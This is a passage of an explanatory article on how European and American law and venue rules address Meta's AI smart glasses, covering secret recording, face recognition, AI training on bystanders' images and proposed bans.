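HateAid argues that selling the glasses is itself a crime under German law, which bans devices that look like everyday objects and are suited to secret recording. Its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) announced a criminal complaint to prosecutors in Frankfurt against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. HateAid wants Germany to ban sales of the second-generation Wayfarer and to require makers to design glasses that cannot film people without their knowledge.

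The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, enforces the ban on disguised devices. In 2017 it used the ban against Cayla, a doll with a microphone and an internet connection. But *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the regulator sees no grounds to ban the glasses, because their light makes recording recognisable. Another German authority disagrees with it about whether people can notice the light.

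The evidence favours Hamburg. Its investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. In a HateAid survey that Soares cites, 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is campaigning against the glasses, but the Hamburg and Dutch tests support the same conclusion.

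A Dutch court may be the first to rule. On 26 November 2026, several groups, including the Consumers' Association and Offlimits, asked a court in Amsterdam to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses. They also want Meta to change glasses that people already own and to stop training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. The optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops in October.

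### The industry's distinction between processing and recording

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, opposes a ban and wants better product design and public information instead. Its guide to smart devices, *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses*, distinguishes processing from recording. Software can use a camera's image for a task, such as translating a menu, without anyone keeping the image. Bitkom therefore argues that a working camera is not always recording, and points out that cars, drones and robot vacuum cleaners also have cameras.

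If glasses photograph a menu to read it, delete the image within a second and send no data elsewhere, a diner at the next table loses very little privacy. A law that treated that image like a video posted on TikTok would give makers no reason to build the safer version.

But the GDPR also covers collecting and using personal data, so it still applies when glasses process a picture without keeping it. Whether the picture is kept might matter more under the German law on disguised devices, which is about secret recording. Bitkom's argument also fits Meta's glasses poorly, because Meta can store the pictures from AI questions and train on them. To benefit from the argument, a maker would have to show that its glasses delete the picture.

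Bitkom's own survey found that 43 percent of people in Germany aged 16 and over have used smart glasses or would like to, but 76 percent do not want others to record them with such glasses. Many people must therefore want to use the glasses without being filmed by someone else's. And 82 percent think it is important that the glasses clearly show when they are recording.

### Face recognition in Europe

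The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify a person, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. Hamburg's investigators found empty database tables for faces in Meta's app, but could not confirm that the glasses recognised anyone. They write that if Meta switched on face recognition, both Meta and the wearer would have to meet the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data.

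If glasses use face recognition to find the wearer's friends, the friends' consent would probably not be enough. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB described a hotel that wants to recognise important guests who have agreed to it. The system has to scan everyone to find them, so the hotel needs consent from all the other guests too. The same problem would arise in a café where glasses scan 30 customers to find two friends.

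A private wearer might still claim the household exemption, and Meta could argue that it isn't responsible for faceprints that never leave the wearer's phone. Regulators could reply that Meta designed the feature and decided how it works. These arguments are unlikely to reach a court while no such feature is on sale in Europe.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds several restrictions, but few of them are aimed at a wearer who wants to know a stranger's name:

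- It bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This could affect a search engine like the one the Harvard students used, but not the glasses themselves.
- It bans live face recognition in public places by the police, with exceptions. The ban does not cover private people or companies.
- It bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as a person's religion or sexual orientation.
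- It classifies systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, so their makers must assess the risks and document how the systems work. Glasses that name passers-by could fall into this category.

The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It could make a recognition feature harder for Meta to sell, but it would do little to stop a stalker who built his own.

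European politicians disagree on whether the existing rules are enough. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position, citing face recognition, weak protection for bystanders and violence against women. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, agreed that the glasses need safeguards but expressed confidence in current EU law, Soares reports.

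### A proposed change to the rules on AI training

EU governments are also considering changes to the GDPR that could weaken the EDPB's position on training. Their proposal would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI. The Commission had wanted to balance this with an unconditional right to object, which would require a company to stop using a person's data on request. The governments removed that right from their version in October 2026. People would rely on the GDPR's existing right to object, under which a company can sometimes keep using the data despite an objection.

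Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the change would reduce people's control over their data and let companies train "without obstacles". "Without obstacles" is a slight overstatement, since a company could still have to weigh its interest against other people's. But a law that names AI training as a possible legitimate interest would make Meta's case easier to argue.

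Even an unconditional right to object helps only people who know someone filmed them. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, called knowing this the first hurdle. A default rule against training on bystanders' pictures would also protect people who never find out, but neither version of the proposal appears to include one.

### What American law restricts

In the United States, people may generally film whatever they can see from a public place. The main exceptions concern intimate images. State laws ban secret filming in places such as changing rooms, and many also ban filming under a person's clothes. These laws apply to both glasses and phones. In September 2026, a man in Massachusetts faced 69 further charges relating to photographing children's intimate parts, after witnesses at a Boston spray pool said he had recorded children with a phone and camera sunglasses. He pleaded not guilty,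 SmarterArticles reports.

The law restricts recording sound more than taking pictures. Federal law lets someone record a private conversation if at least one participant, who can be the person recording, consents. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent, at least when the speakers can reasonably expect privacy. Recording a quiet talk with a friend without the friend's consent may therefore be legal in New York but illegal in California.

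If the glasses record a private conversation between two strangers, neither has agreed to it, so the recording may violate even the federal rule. That depends largely on whether the strangers could expect privacy and whether the wearer meant to record them. People talking loudly on a bus probably have no claim, but two colleagues whispering in an office might. Glasses that collect sound all day would raise this question constantly.

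Illinois and Texas have especially important laws on faceprints. Illinois requires private companies and individuals to inform people in writing and get their written permission before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only when faceprints are collected for commercial purposes. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

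Meta has already paid heavily under both laws, so it has a strong reason to be careful with a feature like NameTag. If the glasses scanned the face of everyone in a café, Meta would struggle to comply because it could not get each customer's permission first. But the laws don't cover an ordinary photo. If an AI model describes a woman's coat, her companion and the letter in her hand without computing a faceprint, the laws offer her little protection.

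In a letter to Meta on 29 October 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey asked about deleting bystanders' data, among other things, and requested answers by 25 November. It is unclear whether Meta has replied. Unlike a subpoena, the letter does not oblige Meta to answer, but a clear answer would tell bystanders whether it is worth asking Meta to delete anything.

### Bans in courts, pools and pubs

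The owner of a place can restrict the glasses without a new law. Courts have strong reasons to do so, because a recording could expose a witness or reveal testimony. Eunews reports that courts in England and Wales have banned Meta's smart glasses, and that visitors have to hand them in at the entrance and collect them when they leave. A ban that named only one maker would not cover Samsung's glasses, which raise the same concerns.

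The federal court in Hawaii extended its ban in June 2025 to all public areas of the courthouse, and the ban includes smart glasses with prescription lenses, according to Xpert.Digital. The same site reports that in February 2026 a High Court judge in London rejected a witness's testimony after discovering that the witness was wearing smart glasses. Courts therefore also have to consider what a witness might hear through the glasses, which a recording light does not reveal.

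On 2 September 2026, Hamburg's state parliament adopted a motion calling for AI glasses to be banned on public transport and in swimming pools. The motion does not itself bring a ban into effect. The Dutch regulator advises venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules, and some British cinemas are considering restrictions.

These bans work best where staff already check people at the door. A court can search bags and store the glasses safely, but a pub usually can't, and its staff may not recognise the glasses as easily as the Seattle bar could recognise Google Glass. A pub's ban still lets a customer who notices a camera complain without arguing about whether filming is rude, and it lets staff ask the wearer to leave.

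The case for a ban is clearest in swimming pools and changing rooms, where a single picture can do serious harm and few people need a camera. Schools also have good reason to restrict the glasses, to protect children from being filmed and to stop pupils from asking an AI for answers during tests. The case for a complete ban is less clear on trains, where a blind passenger may need the glasses to find the right platform or an empty seat.

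Handing in AI glasses is also difficult for people who rely on their prescription lenses, because without them they may not be able to read a menu or follow a trial. Courts could warn visitors in advance to bring an ordinary pair, but someone who walks into a pub on impulse will not have one. A camera cover that staff could see would solve part of the problem.

Once someone has left a venue with a recording, the owner can ban them from returning but usually can't make them delete it.

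### Comparing the proposals

The proposals differ mainly in who has to act.

| Proposal | Supporters | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signals that wearers cannot easily disable | EDPB | More people notice the camera | People who notice but cannot object |
| No AI training on bystanders' recordings | Dutch groups, for people in the Netherlands | Limits what Meta can do with the pictures | Videos that wearers post |
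| Wearers announce that they are recording | Hamburg's regulator | People can object before the recording starts | Wearers who film secretly |
| Bans in particular places | Dutch regulator, Hamburg's parliament | Protects people in pools, courts and similar places | Streets, and glasses that staff do not recognise |
| A ban on sales | HateAid, Dutch groups | Fewer new cameras in public | Glasses that people already own |

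Duties on makers should come first because one change to Meta's software or default settings could protect more people than millions of requests to wearers. Makers also control things that wearers cannot, such as how long a server keeps a picture and whether a model trains on it.

Wearers still need their own duties, because makers can't control whether someone posts a humiliating video. The law can reasonably demand more from someone who publishes a clip of a stranger than from a tourist who translates a sign. The EDPB's version of the household exemption roughly makes this distinction. Hamburg's version would also hold the tourist responsible, even if the tourist never looked at the picture and it was used only to read the sign.

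Limiting what the glasses can do is a middle option between these two. A rule could allow glasses to read text and describe a room but forbid them to name strangers, or require them to delete pictures as soon as the assistant has answered. Blind people would keep most of the help they get from the glasses. The rule would be hard to enforce against someone who sends the pictures to other software, as the Harvard students did, but it would keep a tool like theirs out of the standard product.

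A sales ban would be the simplest option to understand and would spare regulators from judging each feature. But unless it included an exception, it would deprive blind people of a useful aid. It also would not affect the millions of pairs already sold, some of which could become more intrusive through software updates.
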